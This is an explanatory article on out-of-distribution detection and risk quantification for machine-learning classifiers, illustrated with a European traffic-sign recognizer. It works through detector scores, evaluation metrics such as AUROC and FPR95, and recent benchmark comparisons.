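# Out-of-distribution detection and quantified risk for machine-learning components: laboratory methods and real operating conditions

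## What detecting out-of-distribution inputs means

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when a machine-learning component has received an input from a different source than its training data. Such a component is part of a larger system, such as the sign reader in a car, and learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It returns an answer for almost any input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will also label a photograph of an airplane, and may do so with high confidence. A detector should flag the photograph before the rest of the system acts on the label. Some errors will still get through, and a second body of work tries to quantify them.

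### What a test score is evidence of

Developers usually judge a classifier on a test set, a batch of examples that they kept out of training. The reasoning is that of an opinion poll. The developer wants to know the true risk, which is the expected share of errors over the whole source of data, but can only compute the empirical risk, the share of errors in the sample. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) builds its account of shifting data on this pair of definitions. For a classifier $f$, a source $p$ and $n$ test examples, with plain errors as the loss, they are

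$$R_p(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[f(x)\neq y],\qquad \hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

If the test examples are independent draws from $p$, the measured error rate converges to the true risk $R_p(f)$ at a known speed. An error rate of 2% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, which makes it a precise estimate of $R_p(f)$. The true risk $R_q(f)$ for another source $q$ is a different quantity, and more test images from $p$ do not help estimate it.

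A classifier's error rate in use can differ greatly from its error rate in testing. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 1% of signs in clear air and 20% in fog, and 2% of the test images show fog. The test error is then 1.4%. In a week when half the signs stand in fog, the error is 10.5%, although the classifier has not changed. A developer who knew the error rate in fog could reweight the test result for such a week. This is impossible for a kind of input missing from the test set, because the test gives no error rate for it. The assumption that data in use will come from the same source as the training data is called the closed-world assumption. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that system developers often make it.

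### A European sign classifier meets other signs

A car built for European roads might have software that finds patches of the camera image that look like traffic signs, and a classifier that gives each patch one label from a fixed list. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 classes and 51,839 images in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a standard public dataset for this task. In this example, the car's classifier also has about 43 labels, with no label for "none of these".

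A familiar 50 speed-limit sign in fog is a case of covariate shift. The distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but $p(y\mid x)$, the relation between an input and its correct label, stays the same, so the correct label is still 50. It is hard to judge how much such a shift will hurt performance by how drastic it looks to a person. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a camera-and-lidar system missed 0.72% of signs in fog, its worst condition, 0.67% in ordinary daylight, and 0.17% at night, its best. At night, signs reflect headlights and stand out against the dark background, and cars drive more slowly, so the system gets more frames of each sign. The night figure may be too low, because human checkers also find distant signs harder to verify in the dark.

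A foreign sign may or may not belong to a class the model knows. Stop signs in China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia carry local languages, as *TSCLIP* (2024) illustrates, but "stop" is still the right label for all of them, so this is also covariate shift. Such shift can reduce accuracy substantially even between neighbouring countries. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, generated synthetic images of 24 sign types in German and Austrian designs, with matching backgrounds and distortions so that only the pictograms differed. Models trained only on German pictograms scored 98.85% on German test images and 82.03% on the current Austrian ones. A few classes caused most of the drop, including the sign for trucks with trailers, on which accuracy fell to 1.13%. A production system would normally learn from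 many countries, which helps. Zhao and colleagues trained on a worldwide collection, leaving out each target dataset and the rest of its region in turn. A standard image network still reached 94.9% on the German signs, but only 84.6% on the Polish ones.

If the foreign sign has a meaning that is not on the list, the change is called semantic shift. The input belongs to a class the component was never taught, so every label it can give is wrong. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a vehicle developed for the European market. If the sign resembles one the classifier knows, with the same round shape and red border, it is a near semantic shift. An advertising poster that the first stage of the software has mistaken for a sign is a far semantic shift. The literature calls these near-OOD and far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD data as differing from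 the training data only in class, and far-OOD data as also differing strongly in appearance.

Mistakes like the one with the poster can happen in practice. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) lists confusion with other objects in the street among the main difficulties of the task. On a Chinese sign dataset, *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018) tested sign types absent from training separately from background patches that show no sign, because such patches are closer than random noise to what a faulty first stage would pass on. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) shows a successful example in which a system with 41 sign classes marked a green direction board outside those classes as "unknown", but it is a single picture and doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

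Researchers disagree about whether fog should raise an alarm. In the mainstream view, a classifier should cope with changes in appearance, so detection should concentrate on new classes. In line with this view, *COOkeD* counts covariate-shifted inputs, whose appearance has changed, as in-distribution. Yang, Zhou and colleagues describe and largely share the mainstream view in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), but they make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a developer may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats changes in appearance and changes in class as independent axes and gives each its own detector. A warning may be useful even when every class is familiar, because performance may still drop, for example at night. The choice affects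 published results, because the same detector, with the same response to fog, gains on one benchmark and loses on another depending on whether fog counts as in-distribution. If "out-of-distribution" means any input from another source, the term covers both kinds of shift, so writers need to specify which one they mean.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold $t$. In this section, a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, so the detector flags $x$ when $s(x)>t$ and accepts it otherwise. Many formulas can produce a score from a trained network, but the error rates are defined the same way for all of them. Here are invented scores for ten image patches, six from the European source and four from elsewhere.

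| Image patch | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50, clear day | In-distribution | 0.05 |
| Stop sign, clear day | In-distribution | 0.10 |
| Yield sign, light rain | In-distribution | 0.15 |
| No entry, dusk | In-distribution | 0.25 |
| Foreign sign that resembles a European one | OOD, near semantic shift | 0.30 |
| Speed limit 30, partly behind a branch | In-distribution | 0.35 |
| Speed limit 50, dense fog | OOD, covariate shift | 0.45 |
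| Roadworks sign under stickers | In-distribution | 0.60 |
| Foreign sign of an unknown shape | OOD, semantic shift | 0.70 |
| Advertising poster | OOD, far semantic shift | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags the bottom three rows. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. The stickered sign is the only one flagged, so the rate is 1 in 6, or 17%. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it lets through. The first foreign sign and the fogged sign pass, so the rate is 2 in 4, or 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 brings the miss rate to zero and doubles the false-alarm rate to 33%.

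Most papers compare detectors by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Six inputs of one kind and four of the other make 24 pairs, and in three of them the OOD input scores lower. The first foreign sign scores below both the sign behind the branch and the stickered sign, and the fogged sign scores below the stickered one. The AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

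FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector misses when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only six in-distribution inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, which puts the threshold at 0.60. The detector then misses two of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. Removing the stickered sign from the set lowers FPR95 to 25%, while AUROC rises only from 0.875 to 0.95. FPR95 is more stable on real benchmarks, which hold thousands of images, but a small group of difficult in-distribution inputs can still determine its value.

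None of these figures depends on how common OOD inputs are on the road, but that frequency matters a great deal to whoever has to respond to the alarms. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, and one input in a thousand is OOD. Among 100,000 inputs, it detects 80 of the 100 OOD ones and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

Readers also need to check which class a paper calls positive, because this determines what its error rates mean. Yang and colleagues describe the common convention, in which normal inputs are positive. A false positive is then an OOD input that the detector accepts, so the false-positive rate in FPR95 is a miss rate. In a paper that treats OOD inputs as positive, the false-positive rate is the false-alarm rate. Hodge and colleagues sensibly ask engineers to state detector requirements numerically, as a false-positive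 rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%. If X is 20 and Y is 95, a detector that treats OOD inputs as positive must catch 95% of them and may raise false alarms on 20% of normal inputs. If normal inputs are positive, the same requirement means that the detector must accept 95% of them and may miss 20% of OOD inputs.

The AUROC is the same whether in-distribution or OOD inputs count as positive, as long as the scores change sign when the labels are swapped. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are truly positive, depends on which inputs count as positive. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on six news topics and used two other topics as OOD data. The AUROC was 92% either way, but the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision across thresholds, was 100%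 with the training topics as positive and 56% with the OOD topics as positive. Most of that gap comes from the proportions of the two kinds of document, since random guessing would have scored 95% and 4.5% respectively.

### Detecting, bounding and estimating risk

An out-of-distribution alarm flags an input as coming from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not the classifier has misread it. The car may read the fogged 50 sign correctly and misread a clean one the next day. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested separately how well a score detects errors and how well it detects inputs from another distribution.

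A bound applies to an error rate over many inputs. Suppose a developer runs the classifier on 300 fresh European signs, drawn independently, and finds no error. If the true error rate were 1% or more, the probability of finding no error would be at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This bound does not identify which signs the classifier will misread, and it holds only for signs from the same source as the 300. It would not apply on Chinese roads, and the developer could not tell this from the calculation. The more refined guarantees in the literature rest on a similar condition, exchangeability, which means roughly that nothing would distinguish the new inputs from the old ones if the two were mixed.

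The risk of harm is the probability of a harmful outcome per use or per hour of operation, weighted by severity where the analyst has a scale for it. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades confusions between signs by their consequences. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing gets the lowest grade, since it is unlikely to endanger anyone, and reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 gets the highest. Two classifiers that each misread one sign in a hundred can therefore pose very different risks. The paper takes the frequency of each confusion from the GTSRB test set, so its probabilities apply to roads like those in GTSRB. An estimate for a real car would also require data on how often the car meets each sign and whether the driver or a stored map would correct the mistake. It would have to include the fallback, meaning whatever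 the car does after an alarm, because braking hard on a motorway in response to a sign with stickers on it is also dangerous.

### Where the subject came from

Statisticians worked on outliers and anomalies for decades before deep learning, and radar engineers in the Cold War wanted to spot reflections from aircraft of an unknown type. Machine learning took up this problem as novelty detection. Separate work gave simple classifiers a reject option, which let them abstain on doubtful cases. The modern field began in 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline that needs no extra training. It takes the largest class probability from the network's final step, the softmax, and treats a low value as a warning. This probability was a poor measure of confidence, since a network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average of 91%. But real digits mostly scored higher still, and the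 ranking alone gave an AUROC of 90%. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, and many competing scores followed. Safety engineers have since taken up the idea. In their review, Hodge and colleagues place detectors inside the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for its stated conditions of use, and ask developers to decide during design what an alarm will trigger.

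## How a trained model is turned into a detector

A classifier processes an image in stages, and most detectors compute their score from numbers that one of those stages produces anyway. In a typical network for traffic signs, many layers condense the image patch into a list of perhaps 512 numbers, its features $h$. A final layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits $z=Wh+b$, where the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ come from training. The softmax then converts the $K$ logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

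$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

The class with the largest probability becomes the label. Each stage keeps less information about the image than the last. With 43 sign classes, the network reduces 512 features to 43 logits, and the softmax then discards the overall level of the logits. Many detectors that followed the 2016 baseline compute their score at an earlier stage, where more information is left. Most are post hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it.

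### Scores from the output

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses the last stage. With the sign turned so that a higher value means a more unfamiliar input, the score is

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x)=1-\max_k p_k(x).$$

Using the top probability as the score needs no extra data and almost no extra computation. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 on familiar images but does not do this for unfamiliar ones, so their top probability should be lower on average. The method worked well on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with an AUROC of 95% when pictures of scenes served as OOD inputs. The AUROC was only 61% for a program that labels parts of speech, which was trained on newswire and given weblogs, a similar style of text, as OOD inputs.

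Part of the weakness comes from the exponential function, which grows so fast that a modest lead in the logits already gives a probability near 1. Take a classifier with three classes. Suppose its logits are $(8,1,0)$ for a clear stop sign and $(4,-3,-4)$ for an advertising poster. In both cases the leading logit is 7 above the second and 8 above the third, so the top probability is the same:

$$\max_k p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7}+e^{-8}}\approx 0.9988.$$

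The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because a constant added to all of them cancels out of the fraction. Each of the poster's logits is 4 lower than the corresponding logit for the stop sign, so both get the same softmax probabilities.

The simplest remedy is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit, $s_{\text{logit}}(x)=-\max_k z_k$. The stop sign then scores −8 and the poster −4, and the higher score marks the poster as more unfamiliar. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that the softmax and logit scores often perform alike on small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, but the logit score can do substantially better on ImageNet, which has many more classes.

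The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k/T},$$

usually with the temperature $T$ set to 1. For the stop sign the sum is $e^8+e^1+e^0\approx 2984.7$ and the energy about −8.0. For the poster the sum is about 54.7 and the energy about −4.0. The relation to the softmax is exact:

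$$\log\max_k p_k(x)=E(x)+\max_k z_k(x).$$

The right-hand side is $-8.0012+8$ for the stop sign and $-4.0012+4$ for the poster, so both sums equal $-0.0012$. The overall level of the logits cancels in the sum because it enters the two terms with opposite signs, but the energy alone retains it. When one logit is much larger than the rest, as here, the energy and the maximum-logit score are nearly equal. They differ when several logits are high. For $(8,8,0)$, the maximum-logit score stays at $-8$ while the energy falls to $-8.7$.

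In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number, which is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, had top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD test sets, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On two of the sets, textures and house numbers, AUROC was slightly lower than with the softmax. Most of the gain was therefore at the strict threshold that FPR95 uses.

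The paper also argues that training lowers the energy of familiar data, but the argument is incomplete. It says that each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and that the energy of the training images falls as their largest logit rises. However, the training loss is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$, so it depends only on differences between logits. If "stop" is the correct class, $(8,1,0)$ and $(4,-3,-4)$ incur the same loss, even though the first has lower energy. Familiar images often do get higher logits, because patterns that the network has learned tend to produce larger features, but this is an empirical regularity, and an unfamiliar input can be an exception.

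ODIN, which dates from 2017, keeps the softmax and tries to make it more informative. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) combines two changes. The first is to divide the logits by a large temperature, often 1000, before applying the softmax. The probabilities become almost equal, and the largest is approximately

$$\max_k p_k(x;T)\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{\max_k z_k-\bar z}{T}\right),$$

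where $\bar z$ is the mean logit. At a temperature of 1, the top probability depends mainly on the gap to the runner-up, and at 1000 on the lead over the average of all classes. Temperature alone still can't separate the stop sign from the poster, since the lead over the average is 5 for both.

The second change is a small alteration of the image itself. ODIN computes how the top probability responds to each pixel and shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

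$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x\log\max_k p_k(x;T)\big),\qquad s_{\text{ODIN}}(x)=1-\max_k p_k(\tilde x;T).$$

This push tends to raise the scores of in-distribution images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between the two groups. It requires a backward pass to find the direction and a second forward pass to score the altered image. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) reports that the original ODIN method chose $\varepsilon$ from 21 candidate values using an equal mix of in-distribution and OOD images, and repeated the search for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. A car on the road would not have those OOD images in advance. The later paper modified the search so that it needs no OOD images.

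### Distances between features

An output score depends only on features that influence the logits. If an unfamiliar sign differs from the familiar ones only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output, its logits look normal. Feature scores measure how far $h$ lies from the features of the training images, in all directions.

The best-known example, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the data's own spread. The developer computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely features scatter around their class mean in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

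$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with speed-limit signs centred on $(0,0)$ and stop signs on $(10,0)$. In both classes the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. A new image with features $(3,0)$ has a squared distance of $3^2/4=2.25$ from the speed-limit class and $7^2/4=12.25$ from the stop class. Its score is the smaller of the two, 2.25. A second image at $(0,2)$ has squared distances of $2^2/0.25=16$ and $10^2/4+16=41$, so it scores 16. The second image scores higher even though it is closer to the speed-limit centre in ordinary distance, at 2 units against 3, because it lies four standard deviations away in a direction where training images hardly vary, while the first lies only one and a half away.

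In the same example, the first feature is enough to tell the two classes apart, so the final layer may give the second a weight of zero. The image at $(0,2)$ then gets the same logits as a perfectly average speed-limit sign, so softmax, maximum logit and energy, which are all computed from the logits, do not show that it is unusual.

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same spread (covariance) for all classes. This seemed natural for a trained classifier because the correct class probabilities are then a softmax of a linear function of the features, which is the form the final layer already has. Sharing one covariance matrix also has a practical advantage. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that there are typically too few examples per class to estimate a separate matrix for each.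 With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which a few hundred images cannot determine. The problem is worse for rare signs. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign that occurs in so few training images that the model may not learn it at all.

The 2018 method measured distances at several layers, altered the input slightly as ODIN does, and combined the layers with weights from logistic regression. Fitting the weights requires examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the full version again depends on some advance knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs the model will meet. Simpler versions use only the features just before the final layer. The relative Mahalanobis variant subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training features, which reduces the influence of directions that vary in the same way for every class.

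Nearest-neighbour scores drop the Gaussian assumption. The developer stores the feature vectors of the training images, each scaled to length 1, and the score is the distance from the new image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among them:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x)=\left\lVert\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}-\frac{h_{(k)}}{\lVert h_{(k)}\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

A nearest-neighbour search helps when a class forms several clusters. If daytime and night-time stop signs occupy separate regions of feature space, their mean lies in the empty space between them. An image there would have a small Mahalanobis distance and be treated as typical, but a neighbour search would find no training images nearby. The search needs far more memory, but the difference depends on the size of the training set. For 40,000 training signs with 512 features each, it stores about 20 million numbers, while the Mahalanobis method needs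 fewer than 300,000 for 43 class means and one matrix.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. The developer finds the principal directions, those along which the training features vary most, and splits each new feature vector into a part within them and a residual $r(x)$ outside. Familiar images should leave only a small residual. ViM treats its length as the logit of an invented extra class, which amounts to the score

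$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x)=\alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert+E(x),$$

with the energy taken at $T=1$. The factor $\alpha$ is the average largest logit on in-distribution data divided by the average residual length, so that the two terms have a similar size. If those averages are 8 and 0.5, $\alpha$ is 16. A typical sign with an energy of −8 then scores $16\times0.5-8=0$, and a poster with the same logits but a residual of 1.5 scores 16. An input can raise this score through weak logits or through unusual features.

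### Changes to the activations

Some methods leave the score alone and alter the features that go into it. An activation is the output of a single unit in the network, and $h$ is a list of activations. ReAct, which Sun, Guo and Li proposed in 2021, caps every activation at a fixed value $c$ and then computes the energy from the new logits:

$$\bar h_i=\min(h_i,c),\qquad \bar z=W\bar h+b.$$

The cap is usually a high percentile of the activations on in-distribution data, such as the 90th. It was introduced because unfamiliar images were observed to activate a few units very strongly, which can produce an unjustifiably high logit. If normal activations stay below 2 and a poster drives one unit to 9, the cap removes most of that unit's contribution. Familiar images lose much less, so their energy stays low while the poster's rises.

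ASH (2023) does almost the reverse, setting the smallest activations to zero, often as many as 90% of them. Its ASH-S version also multiplies the rest by $e^{S_1/S_2}$, where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums of the activations before and after pruning. For activations $(5,3,1,1)$ with half of them pruned, $S_1=10$ and $S_2=8$, so the factor is $e^{1.25}\approx3.5$ and the result is about $(17.5,10.5,0,0)$. The rationale is that a large network's features contain much more than the class decision requires, so most can be removed without changing the label, and the remainder should give a cleaner signal. This is looser than the rationale for ReAct, but ASH has the practical advantage of needing no statistics from the training data.

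### Disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that a developer trains on the same data from different random starting points. On familiar signs, training has pushed all of them towards the same answers. On an unfamiliar sign nothing has done so, and they may disagree. If $p^{(m)}$ is the output of network $m$, $\bar p$ the average of all $M$ outputs and $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ the entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, then the disagreement is

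$$s_{\text{dis}}(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big(p^{(m)}\big).$$

Suppose two networks classify a blurred patch and both give 50% to "30" and 50% to "80". Their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network also has an entropy of 0.69 by itself, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two values, is zero. If one network instead gives 90% to "30" and the other gives 90% to "80", the average is still 50–50, but each network has an entropy of 0.33 by itself, and the disagreement is 0.37. A single network's softmax cannot distinguish an ambiguous image from one on which training has not settled the answer.

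The main drawback is the extra computation, since five networks need five training runs and five forward passes for every sign. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. If it stays on during use, repeated passes through one network give different answers, and the same formula applies to them. The repeated passes still multiply the running time, and because they share most of their weights, they may all make the same mistake. The main rankings of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do not cover Monte Carlo dropout. They trained networks with and without dropout but switched it off in every test, so their results are not evidence for or against using repeated passes.

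### Training with examples of outliers

All the scores so far rely on the network to react differently to inputs about which it has learned nothing. Outlier exposure, from 2018, trains that reaction directly. The developer gathers a large set of varied images that belong to none of the classes and adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim\text{out}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

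The first term is the usual loss on familiar images. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, about 2.3% each for 43 sign classes. The factor $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The outliers need no class labels, and the trained detector takes no more computation to run than the softmax baseline.

Liu and colleagues replaced the second term with a penalty on energy:

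$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{in}}\big[\max(0,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb E_{x'\sim\text{out}}\big[\max(0,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big].$$

With margins $m_{\text{in}}=-7$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-5$, a stop sign with energy −8 and an outlier poster with energy −4 add no penalty, while an outlier at −6 adds a penalty of 1. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts outlier exposure, which forces a uniform softmax on the outliers, with the energy penalty, which directly optimises the energy gap between in-distribution inputs and outliers. The energy penalty also fixes the level of the logits, which the ordinary loss does not constrain.

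The *energy ood* code page (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists FPR95 for six methods on one type of network. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with a hundred classes.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 74.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.1% | 54.6% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy with outlier training | 3.3% | 47.6% |

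These older figures come from the developers of two of the methods, but they show that a ranking on one dataset may not hold on another. Energy beat Mahalanobis on ten classes but lost to it by 19 points on a hundred. Outlier training gave the best result in both columns, with a large improvement on CIFAR-10. Its outliers came from a huge and diverse collection of web images, from which the researchers had removed the CIFAR images. For the car, the result would depend on whether the outliers resemble what the camera will record. Training on posters and shop signs, for example, may do little to prepare the network for a round Chinese sign with a red border.

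### Models of the inputs themselves

Another approach models the images directly, without using the classifier. A generative model learns a probability density $q(x)$ over images from the training set, and the score is $s_{\text{lik}}(x)=-\log q(x)$. An image that the training source rarely produces should have a low density and therefore a high score. However, Li and colleagues note that such models can assign higher likelihood to OOD inputs than to in-distribution ones. The method needs no class labels, but it needs a second network, which may be larger and slower than the classifier.

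Reconstruction error avoids computing a density. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. If the network has only practised on European signs, it should rebuild those well and other things badly, so the score is the squared difference between the image and its copy:

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2.$$

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel added to the classifier a component that reconstructs the input, and used the quality of the reconstruction to judge whether an example was abnormal. This beat the softmax on some tasks but not all. Reconstruction also works on features instead of pixels. A standard form uses principal component analysis (PCA), the technique behind ViM's principal directions. It rebuilds the feature vector $h$ as $\hat h$ from those directions alone and takes the relative error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ as the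 score. This takes much less computation because it needs no second network.

The methods differ widely in what they need. All of them also need in-distribution images to set the threshold.

| Method | Data beyond the trained classifier | Work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum logit, energy | None | One forward pass |
| ODIN | Images for tuning $\varepsilon$ and $T$, originally including OOD images | Two forward passes, one backward |
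| Mahalanobis | Labelled training features | One pass, one distance per class |
| Nearest neighbours | Stored features of the training set | One pass, then a search |
| ViM, PCA reconstruction | Training features | One pass, one projection |
| ReAct | A sample of training activations | One pass |
| ASH | None | One pass, plus sorting the activations |
| Deep ensemble | Original training data, for every extra network | One pass per network |
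| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network trained with dropout | Many passes |
| Outlier exposure | Large unlabelled set of outliers, and further training | One pass |
| Likelihood, pixel reconstruction | Training images for a second model | One pass through the second model |

### What recent comparisons favour

Every method above predates 2025. The comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tests which post-hoc scores still perform well, and whether the trained network can be used to choose among them. They ran 22 scores, half computed from logits or probabilities and half from features. The classifiers were VGG-13, an older convolutional network that they trained from scratch, and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that they fine-tuned from an existing model. They trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet, with five runs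 for each setup.

Benchmarks usually divide OOD datasets into near and far by judgment. The researchers instead measured each dataset's distance from the training data, using the features of CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, and sorted the datasets into near, mid and far. Because the distance depends on the training data, photographs of house numbers counted as mid for CIFAR and far for TinyImageNet. To grade a score, the researchers accepted predictions in order, starting with the most familiar-looking inputs, and tracked the risk of error as the accepted share grew. They then looked for the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one in each setting.

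| Task | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors on familiar data | Softmax and related probability scores | Softmax and related probability scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No single family |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

Several of these are newer scores related to those above. NNGuide multiplies an energy term by the similarity to the nearest training features. CTM takes the cosine of the angle between the features and the weight vector of the closest class. fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, relative to their distance from the training mean. Kernel PCA is a nonlinear form of the reconstruction score, and the residual score uses only the first half of ViM. pNML is a score from information theory.

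Energy and the maximum logit remain competitive for near-OOD inputs on a convolutional network, as does ViM for far-OOD inputs on a transformer. Plain softmax is still among the best scores for finding the classifier's own mistakes. The original Mahalanobis score has done worse. A 2025 version that first scales all features to the same length beat it in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the ViT ones, but rarely reached the leading group. In another test, on ImageNet, the scaled version was the best score in 34% of cases and the original in 6%.

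The researchers link these patterns to the geometry of the features. Late in training, the features of each class tend to cluster tightly around their mean, and the means line up with the weight vectors of the final layer. This is called neural collapse. On a measure of misalignment where lower values mean more collapse, VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13 and the ViTs between 0.85 and 1.27. When the features have collapsed, the angle to a class weight vector describes a familiar input well, which suits CTM. The fine-tuned ViTs keep more structure from their earlier training, and scores that measure the part of the features outside their main directions work better for them.

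They also tested whether cleaning up the features improves a detector. Their projection filter keeps only the principal directions of the training features,

$$\hat h=PP^{\top}(h-\mu)+\mu,$$

where the columns of $P$ are the directions to keep and $\mu$ is the mean feature vector, and then computes the usual score from $\hat h$. The developer can find one set of directions for all classes, or use a separate set for the class that the network predicts. On VGG-13, the common set improved Mahalanobis in 50 of 64 paired comparisons. This fits the formula, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by the variance in each direction and so magnifies noise wherever that variance is tiny. Even so, the improved Mahalanobis did not enter any leading group. CTM, by contrast, became significantly worse on VGG-13 when the directions came from the predicted class. On the ViTs, the common set brought a small gain for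 most output scores, and class-specific directions helped reconstruction error and a gradient-based score more. A projection that removes noise for one detector can remove the signal for another: the residual score consists entirely of what the common projection throws away.

Other recent comparisons also found no single best detector. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models that shared one network design and differed only in training recipe. No detector was best for all recipes. Recipes that raised accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending training images together, slightly lowered the average AUROC. In medical imaging, feature scores did better on a 2025 benchmark called OpenMIBOOD. Li and colleagues, however, judge that simple scores such as the softmax still tend to match the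 state of the art, even on more sophisticated benchmarks.

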